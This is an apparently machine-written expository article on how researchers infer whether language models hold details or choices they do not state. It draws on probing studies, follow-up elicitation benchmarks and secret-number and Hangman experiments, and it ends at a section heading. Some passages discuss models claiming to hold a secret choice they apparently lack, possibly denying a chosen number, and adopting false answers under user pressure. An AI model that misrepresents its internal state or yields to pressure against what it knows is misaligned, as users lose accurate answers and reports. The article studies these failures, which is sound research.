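# Inferring hidden knowledge in language models from brief or uniform answers

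## What a short answer leaves open

Large language models' answers often contain less than the models could produce on the same subject. When a user asks when Barack Obama was born, a model may output "1961", and when the user then asks for the day, it outputs "August 4". These answers don't show whether the day was present in the model, in any form, when it produced the year. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses the same birth date to illustrate that a factual question can have correct answers at several levels of detail. The study of hidden knowledge in language models is largely an attempt to settle whether such details were present earlier, including in cases where a model answers "yes" or rates something "4 out of 5" and then produces a finer distinction on further questioning.

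There are three ways to read the second answer. The day may have been an active distinction, meaning that the model internally represented "August 4" when it output "1961" but left it out of the answer. It may have been a stored distinction, meaning that it was recoverable from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) but not represented while the model was answering the first question. Or it may be a constructed distinction, which the model first produced in response to the follow-up, from its wording or from new computation. A constructed distinction can be accurate. If the user then asks for the weekday, a model can work out from the date that August 4, 1961 was a Friday, even if the weekday played no part in its earlier computation.

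Philosophers similarly distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are at the front of a person's mind, from standing beliefs, which are stored. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this distinction to language models, placing standing beliefs in the weights and occurrent beliefs in the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would immediately agree with, such as that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. Tacit beliefs only partly resemble constructed distinctions, because a tacit belief follows easily from what the person already believes, while a constructed distinction may not follow from any existing belief.

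The readings predict different things. If the day was active, an observer with access to the model's internals should be able to find it there before anyone asks the follow-up. If it was merely stored, the observer should not find it, but the model should output "August 4" just as reliably in a new conversation where nobody has mentioned the year. If the day was constructed, the answer should depend on the wording of the follow-up, on chance, or on whether the model has room to write out intermediate steps. Reliability across new conversations is therefore evidence against a day invented on the spot, but it doesn't distinguish active from stored, since both predict it. Invention is implausible for Obama anyway, because a guess at the day would be right about one time in 365, so the open question is whether the day was active or only stored.

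### From text to answer

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every position. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. A hidden state depends only on the text up to its own position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains.

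The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. When only two answers are considered, such as YES and NO, their probabilities depend only on the margin m, which is the YES logit minus the NO logit. The probability of YES is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of zero gives 50 percent.

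A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for Mark Bils's date of birth, and the sampled answers included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". The year is correct and stayed the same, but the month and day changed. This is roughly what we would expect if the year was stored or active and the model constructed the rest, and it shows that a detailed answer doesn't guarantee detailed knowledge.

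The model generates each token from all the text so far, so it answers a follow-up question using the whole conversation, including the first question, its own "1961" and the new request. It can draw on the hidden states at earlier positions, which depend only on the earlier text and so are the same whether the software saves or recomputes them. A day that was active during the first answer could therefore feed into the second. But the new question also triggers new computation, which can retrieve the day from the weights or make one up. This makes the second answer weak evidence about whether the day was active during the first. Some current systems also write out reasoning before the visible answer, and the full date may have been written there.

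### Many internal states, one answer

Suppose a user asks whether Obama was born in August, and the model's hidden state is just two numbers. The first measures the evidence for August. The second is the day of the month, or zero if the model represents no day. Suppose also that the margin between YES and NO equals the first number and does not depend on the second. Then the states (2, 4) and (2, 0) both produce a margin of 2 and a probability of about 88 percent for YES. Greedy decoding outputs "yes" for both, although only the first state represents the day. Someone who sees only "yes" cannot tell which state produced it, and asking the same question repeatedly would not help, because the two states give the same probabilities. A third state, (0.1, 0), gives YES a probability of only about 52 percent. Greedy decoding still outputs "yes", but the probabilities would distinguish this state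 from the other two.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. The network is a smooth function of its weights, so two prompts can share a hidden state only for a vanishingly small set of weight values, which random initialisation misses and ordinary training never reaches. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, with no collisions. The guarantee has exceptions, including models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits and models in which two tokens share exactly the same vector. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from hidden states to output probabilities, under the same assumptions. If this extension is right, different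 prompts typically remain distinguishable in the output probabilities, and the difference can disappear only when the model outputs a single word.

The theorem guarantees that two hidden states differ, but not that they differ by much or that any later computation uses the difference. It therefore doesn't show that the model "had" every distinction all along. A hidden state that identifies the prompt also identifies the person it names, and anyone with an almanac can then look up that person's birthday. In this weak sense, the hidden state contains Obama's birthday as soon as the model has processed his name, even if its training data never mentioned the date. A distinction counts as active only if the model itself has looked up the fact.

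The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, limits what a short answer can reveal. It states that in a chain X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y, I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If X is the input, Y the hidden state and Z the answer, then the answer can reveal no more about the input than the hidden state does, and it usually reveals far less. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) proves a layer-by-layer version for information about which features belong to which object.

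This needs two qualifications. First, the inequality concerns information about the input, and Obama's birthday is not in the question. It comes from the weights, so a late layer can add it without violating the inequality. Second, processing can make information far easier to use without adding any. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained simple classifiers to name the object in a photograph from successive layers of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. The error rate was 99 percent on the raw pixels and 31 percent at the last block of layers, although the pixels contained all the information about the photograph that the later layers had. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) makes the same point about text. The vectors that the language model BERT computes from a sentence contain no more information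 than the sentence, but they are much more useful to other programs.

### Brief answers and uniform answers

A brief answer, such as "1961", gives little detail about one case. An answer is uniform if a model gives it for cases that differ, as when it grades fifty essays and gives every one "4 out of 5". The grades would still be uniform if each came with the same page of commentary, so a uniform answer need not be brief.

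Brief answers and uniform answers call for different evidence. For a brief answer, a researcher has to establish whether the model had further detail about that case when it answered. For uniform answers, the question is whether the model's internal states distinguished the cases in the relevant way, such as by separating better essays from worse ones. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof makes it almost certain that the states differ somehow, so a difference alone shows very little. The researcher needs essays whose quality is known independently, and has to show that the internal differences track that quality.

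Ratings also can't be checked against a reference work, as dates can. If a model answers "August 4" and a reference work confirms it, the match is unlikely to be chance. But if a model asked to be more exact changes "4 out of 5" to "3.8", the answer doesn't show whether the model already had that number or invented it to satisfy the request.

### Probes, elicitation and the word "knows"

When a model gives only a short answer, researchers can examine its hidden states directly. They train a probe, which is a small classifier (or a small regression for quantities such as years), to predict a property from those states without changing the model. Alain and Bengio, who introduced linear probes, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

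Researchers often probe language models for birth years. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that simple linear methods can predict a person's birth year from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at the question mark, before the model answers. But this does not show that the model uses that information. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B does. They gave the model a name followed by "was born in 19" and measured which decade it predicted. Their probe associated a component of the hidden state at the name's last token with birth year. They replaced that component with the same component from a person born at another time. If the model relies on it, the prediction should move towards the other person's decade.

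The intervention partly worked. With the best probe, the squared error against the other person's decade fell to 7.1, from 13.7 with no intervention. But the probe that fitted the birth years most closely left the error at 13.7, because it had picked up differences that the model was not using. The experiment is good evidence that a rough birth year is active as soon as the model has processed the name. It did not test for the day, so it provides no evidence about "August 4".

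The other way is elicitation, meaning any change of prompt, sampling or training intended to get a model to state what it did not state at first. The follow-up question about Obama is the simplest form. Yona and colleagues devised another, which makes the answer less specific rather than more. They sample several answers and have a language model output only what the answers share, so the three dates for Mark Bils become "1958". With scoring that accepts coarser answers, this raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average over standard decoding.

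A model's failure to answer a question is hard to interpret, because the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it when asked that way. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies with dates written in the form "October 2, 1996". Some could state a person's full birth date but failed when asked for the year alone, because they had to write the month and day first. Models that could name nearly everyone's birth month also struggled to say whether the month was even-numbered. After 10,000 training examples of that task, they were right 76 percent of the time when they answered directly and 94 percent when they wrote the month out first, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So a model can give a wrong "yes" about a month it has stored, then answer correctly after writing the month out, without being given any new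 facts.

The claim that "the model knows the day" is therefore incomplete until someone says what would count as knowing. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) observes that researchers on language models have used the word rather unclearly, while philosophers offer several competing definitions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge by scoring each plausible answer and counting how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one. They object to judging a model by one output because outputs vary with the phrasing of the question and the decoding method. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states, and they speak of hidden knowledge when the probe's scores favor correct answers more often than the output probabilities do.

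The count is closely related to the AUC, a common measure for probes. The AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. It usually pools cases across a whole dataset, whereas Gekhman and colleagues compute their measure separately for each question. Suppose a model outputs "August 5" for Obama's birthday but gives August 4 the second-highest score. It fails a test based only on its answer, but it has ranked the right day above 29 of the other 30 days in August, which is a score of 0.97 on their measure.

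## What follow-up questions bring out

A model may give a coarse answer because it has stored nothing more precise. A person who is unsure of a colleague's birthday will name only the year, or perhaps the decade, and a language model could answer "1961" for the same reason. It therefore helps to know whether the level of detail in models' answers depends on the detail they have stored before inferring that a model has stored the exact day but left it out.

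### Coarse answers and uncertainty

GRANOLA QA (Yona et al., 2024) gives each question a list of correct answers, ordered from fine to coarse. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. A separate informativeness score gives a match with the i-th answer exp(−λ(i − 1)), which is 1 for the finest answer and falls for coarser ones at a rate set by λ. The dataset has 12,452 questions, with an average of 2.9 answers each.

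Counting coarse but correct answers as right raised accuracy by only about 5 points with ordinary decoding, because the models nearly always gave a detailed answer, right or wrong. The same change in scoring raised accuracy by nearly 20 points for aggregated answers. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM 2-M got 50 percent of the questions wrong and gave correct but coarse answers to 5 percent. Aggregation cut the errors to between 35 and 37 percent and raised the share of correct but coarse answers to 20 percent.

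With aggregation, accuracy also held up for obscure people and places, while accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have coarse knowledge even of very rare subjects. They acknowledge that some of this apparent knowledge may be guesswork, since a model can guess "Russia" from a Russian-sounding name but is unlikely to guess the city.

These results make it harder to infer from a short answer that a model knows more detail. An aggregated "1958" for Mark Bils looks like a plain "1961" for Barack Obama. The Obama answer may be short only because a year was enough, but the Bils answer is short because the samples disagreed about the day, so the model had no settled day to leave out. Yona and colleagues got a similar effect without aggregation by prompting the model to match the detail of its answer to its uncertainty.

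GRANOLA needs a list of acceptable answers for every question. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement with a program that scores how coarse any text is, from 0 to 100. The program places each phrase on a learned map, with general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out, then converts the position into a score using a model trained on GRANOLA's lists. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and the same sentence with "the United States" scores 55. Given two answers to the same question at different levels of detail, the program ordered them correctly 89 percent of the time.

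Ellinger and colleagues applied Granuscore to 16,689 questions from four benchmarks. Models' wrong answers were somewhat finer than their correct ones, averaging 66.0 against 69.6, which fits the finding that models overcommit to detail. But the questions they got wrong also required finer answers (the reference answers averaged 45.8, against 59.4 for the questions they got right), so difficulty may explain much of the difference. The gap in coarseness between a model's answer and the reference answer predicted failure only modestly, with an AUC of 0.62. Granuscore is useful for finding answers that are coarser than their questions require, but it can't show whether the model had more specific information.

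### Stored facts that models fail to recall

Follow-up questions matter most when a model has stored a detail but the first question failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They put the questions to 13 models, sampled eight responses per question, and obtained over 4 million graded answers.

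For each question q, the grade is g(q) = c/(c + i), where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Vague and partly correct responses count as neither. A model encodes a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared in training. Both tasks supply the Wikipedia text up to the answer, typically about 100 words. In one, the model completes the sentence, and in the other, it answers a question about it.

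Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on each of four plain questions asked without that text: two direct questions and two reverse questions, which swap what is given and what is asked. This standard is deliberately stricter than the one for encoding. One success is enough to show that a fact is stored, but to count as knowing it, the model must still answer correctly when the wording or direction of the question changes. They test encoding without thinking (intermediate text before the answer) and test knowing both with and without it.

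One of the paper's examples is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first show?" and the reverse question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Suppose a model completes the Wikipedia sentence correctly seven times out of eight, and so encodes the fact. If it also passes all four plain questions, its profile is direct recall. If it reliably names the Boardwalk but gives the wrong band on the reverse questions, it doesn't know the fact by this definition. Its profile is then recall with thinking if thinking corrects the reverse answers, and recall failure if it doesn't.

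A model that can't complete the sentence and fails the plain questions has an encoding failure. It might still answer the questions correctly with thinking, for instance by recalling that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played. Calderon and colleagues call this profile "inference without encoding".

The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the 13 models. The Gemma models are Google's smaller open models, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

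| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma3-27b | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma3-1b | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini-3 models, which were frontier systems when the study ran, encode 95–98 percent of the facts, while GPT-5.2 encodes 92 percent. Without thinking, the frontier models fail to recall 25–33 percent of all the facts (the paper elsewhere gives 26–34 percent, which fits its table slightly better). In models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65 percent of the facts that they encode but fail to recall without it. For GPT-5, that is 21.5 of 33.7 percentage points, or 64 percent.

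These figures overstate how often a plain follow-up question would fail, because a fact counts as known only if the model also answers the reverse questions correctly. GPT-5 passed the direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encodes and the reverse questions for 74 percent. For a follow-up about Obama's birthday, only the direct question of when he was born matters, not the reverse question of who was born on August 4.

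Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least-visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. A failed follow-up about a little-known person is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the detail. Passing the encoding test is evidence that the model stores a distinction, but it has no bearing on whether the distinction was active during an earlier short answer.

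### What the question supplies

The encoding test gives the model about a hundred words of helpful text, which could make the answer easy to guess. Calderon and colleagues screened out facts where this was the case. The smallest Gemma model also failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, so the text evidently doesn't let every model guess the answer. But a stronger model can infer more from the same text, so some of the rise in encoding with model size may be better guessing.

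Multiple-choice questions give a model more information because they include the answer, so the model has to recognize it rather than recall it. When Calderon and colleagues gave the models four options for each question, the models no longer did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have the association in both directions and that their only difficulty is recalling it.

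Another explanation is that the model sees "Oasis" among the options and checks each band in turn, using only the stored fact that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. It could then pick the right band without having stored the association in the other direction, from the club to the band. Recognition is good evidence that the model has stored something connecting the two, but it doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer unprompted.

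A model is also more likely to pass a recognition test by luck. If it guesses at random among four options each time, it has about a 3 percent chance of getting more than half of eight attempts right. If it has a fixed but groundless preference for one of the four names, it passes a quarter of the time, and repeating the question doesn't reveal the guess. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options, which controls for a preference for option A but not for a preference for a famous band.

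Researchers ran into a stronger version of the same problem before chatbots, when they tested models such as BERT by having them fill in a blank after words like "Dante was born in". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the words around the name with vectors tuned on 800 example facts for each type of question. This raised accuracy on a standard benchmark to 48.6 percent, from 42.2 percent for the best earlier method. They then tuned prompts for a network with random weights, which cannot have stored any facts, and it still gave some correct answers.

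The prompts had learned patterns from the example facts. A simple classifier trained only on those examples, without BERT, got 24.6 percent of the test facts right. It learned, for instance, that an organisation with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, concluded that it was still unclear whether tuned prompts did better because they added new knowledge to the models. Anyone who rewrites a question until a chatbot gets it right is doing something similar by hand.

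### Whether thinking retrieves or constructs

If GPT-5 names the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis first played only after thinking, it may have retrieved the fact or deduced it. Calderon and colleagues think retrieval is the main explanation. Thinking let models give 40–65 percent of the facts they had encoded but didn't directly know, but only 5–20 percent of the facts they hadn't encoded. If models were mostly deducing answers, it should matter less whether they had stored the particular fact. However, as Calderon and colleagues partly concede, a model that never stored where Oasis first played may also lack the surrounding facts it would need to deduce it.

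Calderon and colleagues have better evidence against a third possibility, that thinking merely makes answers more varied, so that one is eventually right. In the models trained to think, thinking made correct answers more consistent across the eight samples. The three larger Gemma models, which they only prompted to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but less often got nearly all of them right. One correct date among several attempts is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored the date, particularly if the model wasn't trained to think.

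Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, separated the effect of extra computation from the effect of what the thinking contains. They replaced the thinking of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. The filler contains no facts, so the model cannot have deduced the answers from written steps. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the length mattered. The most likely explanation is that the model had stored the answers but failed to retrieve them when it responded immediately.

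Filler accounted for only part of the benefit. The model's real thinking tended to list facts related to the question, so Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking turned off. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model had answered "Jitari Malla" without thinking. It correctly named Birendra when given the list of earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler of similar length.

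Gekhman and colleagues interpret this as related facts making retrieval easier, and they may be right. But in the king of Nepal example, the model could also have constructed the answer. It could have stored the order of the kings without storing that Birendra was the tenth, and then counted. The correct answer looks the same either way, and the example shows that there may be no sharp line between retrieving a fact and working it out from related facts.

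Written thinking can also lead a model to a wrong detail. On the first set of questions, answers were correct 41.4 percent of the time when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. Harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a difference when they compared attempts at the same question.

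A model may know a fact even if it fails to recall it after thinking. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared four reasoning models with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They concluded that the models don't by default recall facts as well as they can, and that further training can improve their recall.

### Planted answers

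A user who asks "Wasn't he born on August 4?" has supplied the day, so a "yes" reveals little about whether the model already knew it. Researchers can measure the influence of such suggestions by putting false answers in the prompt. When a model that had been answering correctly switches to the false answer, that answer almost certainly came from the prompt.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes such an experiment with capital cities. Each prompt stated a false capital and then asked for the capital of the same country. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage supporting it raised the probability of the false capital in all 31 models tested, with a median increase of 0.19 and a maximum of 0.57. Capitals are among the best-documented facts, so supporting detail might have an even larger effect on an obscure fact, such as a little-known person's birthday.

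Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether a model could still give the true answer after being pressed into a false one. They kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed it towards a fixed false answer over up to four turns, beginning with a flat contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, adopted the false answer for 300 of 313 questions. Of those 300 questions, it answered 8 percent correctly when asked again in the same conversation and 89 percent when asked in a new one.

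The two follow-ups also differed in wording, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison on 46 cases, keeping the wording of the final question fixed. Llama answered correctly 16 times when the question followed the whole conversation, and 42 times when it followed only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. In most of these cases, the model evidently still had the fact, but a follow-up in the original conversation would not have revealed it.

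Other models behaved differently. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer almost as often, on 62 of 67 questions, but then answered all 62 correctly in the same conversation. Six larger open models adopted false answers 87 times in total. They later gave the right answer 79 times in the same conversation and 75 times in a new one, so starting a new conversation did not generally improve accuracy. None of the models was a leading commercial system, and those may not behave like Llama 3.2 3B. Whether or not it improves accuracy, a new conversation is still the better test of stored knowledge because it removes the user's hints.

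### Controls for a follow-up question

One check these results suggest is whether the follow-up is worded neutrally. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural versions, and found no significant differences. Dutta and colleagues found that the effect of pressure depended heavily on its wording and timing. In one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, spreading the pressure over successive turns, rather than applying it all at the end, raised the adoption of false answers by 27.3 percentage points. Rephrasing seems to matter much more when a question applies pressure than when it is neutral. For Obama, a neutral follow-up would be "What is Barack Obama's full date of birth?", asked in a new conversation that doesn't mention 1961.

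A question with a false presupposition is a harder test. A researcher might write "Obama was born on August 14, 1961. What day of the week was that?" If the model replies that the date was August 4, the correction is good evidence that it had stored the date, since the prompt gave a different one. If it works out the weekday for August 14, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't know the date, because models sometimes let errors pass that they could have corrected. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, included statements that at least one model failed to challenge even when asked to verify them.

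Answers to follow-up questions need more than two categories. Dutta and colleagues collected 126 responses from conversations in which a model had adopted a false answer. Of these, 68 were correct, 20 repeated the false answer, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and 2 gave some other answer. Counting every response that wasn't correct as ignorance would have grouped the 36 evasive responses with the 20 that repeated the false answer.

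Asking the same question in several new conversations tests whether the detail is stable. A stable answer can still be a guess, because models don't guess evenly. A model that favours one date could give it for everyone whose birthday it hadn't stored, whereas three guesses spread evenly over the 365 days of the year would match only about once in 133,000 attempts. Agreement is therefore weak evidence of knowledge until the researcher knows how often the model repeats an answer when it is guessing.

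A researcher can get that baseline by asking several times for the birthday of an invented person, which the model cannot know. If the model gives a single confident date for that person too, its consistency about Obama's birthday is only weak evidence that it knows the date, although its accuracy is still good evidence.

The invented items should also be plausible enough that the model might wrongly accept them. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which four models read a list of words and then had to say whether a particular word had been in it. The models were restricted to the component that keeps a compressed running summary of the text. They wrongly answered yes for between 45 and 99 percent of absent words that were closely associated with the list, depending on the model, but three of the four did so for no more than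 10 percent of absent words that were unrelated to it.

Those error rates come from deliberately impaired models, so they don't describe normal use. The same design can still test how readily a model makes up birthdays, but the invented people need to be plausible. A model might decline to give a birthday for a string of random letters yet supply one every time for an invented senator with a convincing biography.

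Ratings need similar checks. If a model refines "4 out of 5" to "3.8", a researcher can ask for the finer score in many new conversations, sometimes mentioning that another grader gave 4.4. The researcher can also submit the same essay under two students' names. If one copy repeatedly gets 3.8 and the other 4.2, the difference comes from the names or something else unrelated to the writing. If the scores stay the same across these tests and rank better essays above worse ones, the model can distinguish the essays more finely than its first grades did, but it may have made those distinctions only when asked for decimals.

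## Whether the model had an unstated choice in mind

When a user asks a chatbot to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret, the chatbot will often reply that it has one. If it later answers "yes" to "Is it seven?", the user will probably assume that it chose seven at the start. No reference work can confirm this, as one could confirm Barack Obama's birthday. Either the model already represented seven as its choice when it claimed to have a number, or it settled on seven only when the user asked.

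### Regenerating the reveal

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, proposed a test based on twenty questions, with the chatbot asked to think of an object and the user trying to identify it through yes-or-no questions. Suppose the user gives up and asks for the object, and the chatbot says "hamster", which fits all its earlier answers. The user then regenerates the response, and this time the chatbot says "rabbit", which also fits. According to Shanahan and colleagues, this will sometimes happen, and it could not happen if the chatbot had thought of an object at the start. They describe the chatbot as keeping every object that fits the conversation "in superposition", with each answer ruling some out, but they don't claim that the model represents this set internally.

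The argument works because regenerating the last response doesn't change the earlier text or the hidden states the model computes from it. If those states already encoded the choice of a hamster and the model reported its choice honestly, "hamster" should get nearly all the probability. A single "rabbit" would be weak evidence against this, since sampling occasionally picks an improbable token, but dozens of reveals spread over several animals would be strong evidence that the model hadn't settled on one.

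Getting the same object every time would not show that the model had already chosen it, because the model might tend to give that answer to the final question anyway. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) asked models to reveal their secret words in Hangman, where one player guesses the other's word letter by letter. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave "planet" far more often than any other word.

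Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a similar test on two recent open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When a later question asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option about 99.9 percent probability. This rules out an inability to keep or report a secret as the reason for the spread.

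### What can carry over between turns

A secret number could in principle be stored in the hidden states from earlier turns, which chat software often saves. But those states depend only on the text, so they can contain a number only if the text determines which number it is. If a hundred conversations all consist of the same request followed by "DONE", the model can't have picked three in one and eight in another.

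The model could still make a genuine choice in two ways. It could settle on the same number, such as seven, whenever it processes that request, or its choice could depend on the wording of its own reply. "Got it!" and "Okay, ready" produce different hidden states, so the model might settle on seven after one and four after the other. Regenerating the reveal would not change either kind of choice, because the earlier wording stays the same. Shkolnikov fixed the reply as "DONE", which rules out a choice that varies with the wording. The spread of answers is also evidence against a constant choice, although a model could conceivably represent one number and fail to report it.

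Baldelli and colleagues present a proof that seems to exclude even these possibilities. They consider an agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation. Suppose a game of Hangman has reached the pattern "_ l _ _ e t", which fits both "planet" and "closet", and the user guesses "n". The right reply is yes for "planet" and no for "closet". The conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent's reply probabilities must be the same too, and they can't be right for both words. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such agent can answer consistently with a fixed word while the conversation leaves that word undetermined.

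This conclusion is too strong. An agent that always uses "planet" would answer consistently, and the user still couldn't work out the word from the first few guesses. The proof shows only that an agent with no private memory can't hold "planet" in one conversation and "closet" in another with exactly the same text. The same limit applies to the saved hidden states.

Models that write out reasoning before they answer can make a choice in that reasoning, but the software may discard it before the next turn. In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with Gemini 3 in Google's chat interface, which displays a summary of the model's reasoning. In the summary for the first turn, the secret word was "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, Gemini answered no, and in the new summary the word was "JUNGLE". This is a single conversation, but it suggests that the model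 had chosen a word when it claimed to have one, then lost it by the next turn. Regenerating the final reveal would miss such a choice, because it tests only whether the choice is still available at the end.

### The sum-to-one test

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, devised a test that doesn't require the model to reveal its number. Each conversation contained a request to think of an integer between 1 and n, an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, and a single question, "Is the number you're thinking of i?" They asked about each value of i in 200 separate conversations and recorded how often the model answered yes.

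An honest player with a fixed number should produce "yes" rates that sum to 1. Let p(x) be the probability that the player chooses x. The player chooses before hearing the question, so p(x) doesn't depend on i. An honest player says yes only when i is the chosen number, so the probability of a yes to i is p(i). Adding over all the numbers gives

P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to n) = p(1) + … + p(n) = 1,

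because the player always chooses exactly one number. The player doesn't have to choose evenly. Someone who picks seven in 60 percent of games and three in the rest will say yes to seven 60 percent of the time, to three 40 percent of the time, and never to anything else.

For n = 10, 11 of the 17 models had sums of 0.05 or less, including three of the four GPT-4o versions tested (counting GPT-4o-mini), GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They almost always answered no, whichever number the question named. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models are estimating whether a guess is likely to be right, and with ten numbers it usually isn't. If a model gives each number a one-in-ten chance, "no" is the more likely answer every time, so always choosing the more likely answer never produces a yes.

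A sum near zero shows that a model had no fixed number or didn't answer honestly, but it doesn't show which, since a model that had settled on seven and denied it would get the same score. Three models came close to 1: Llama 3.1 8B at 0.98, Llama 3.1 405B at 1.195, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 1.085. The table shows how many times GPT-4o said yes to each number in 200 conversations.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
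|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 0 | 0 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 40 | 121 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 217 |

Dividing the "yes" counts by 200 gives a rate of 0.605 for seven, and the rates sum to 1.085. The standard error of the sum is about 0.06, so 1.085 is compatible with 1. On its face, GPT-4o appears to pick a number and answer truthfully about it, choosing seven in about 60 percent of games and six in about 20 percent.

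However, a model with no number in mind could produce the same row. People asked to name a number say seven disproportionately often. If a model answered yes to each number at the rate people choose it, its "yes" rates would sum to exactly 1 even though it had never chosen a number. The conversations were also identical up to the question, so any number in GPT-4o's hidden states should have been the same every time. An honest player who always has seven in mind would say yes to seven in all 200 conversations and never to six.

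A fixed choice also can't explain how the sum changes with the range of numbers. For the same version of GPT-4o, the sum was 2.18 with three numbers, 1.6 with five, 0.92 with seven, 2.025 with nine and 0.08 with twenty. A sum of 2.18 means GPT-4o said yes 73 percent of the time, averaged across the three numbers. The result for ten numbers therefore looks like a coincidence.

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raised the rate for seven to 0.895 and brought the sum to 0.985. These changes can't reflect a firmer choice of seven, because temperature doesn't affect the hidden states before the question.

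### Contradictions in a longer game

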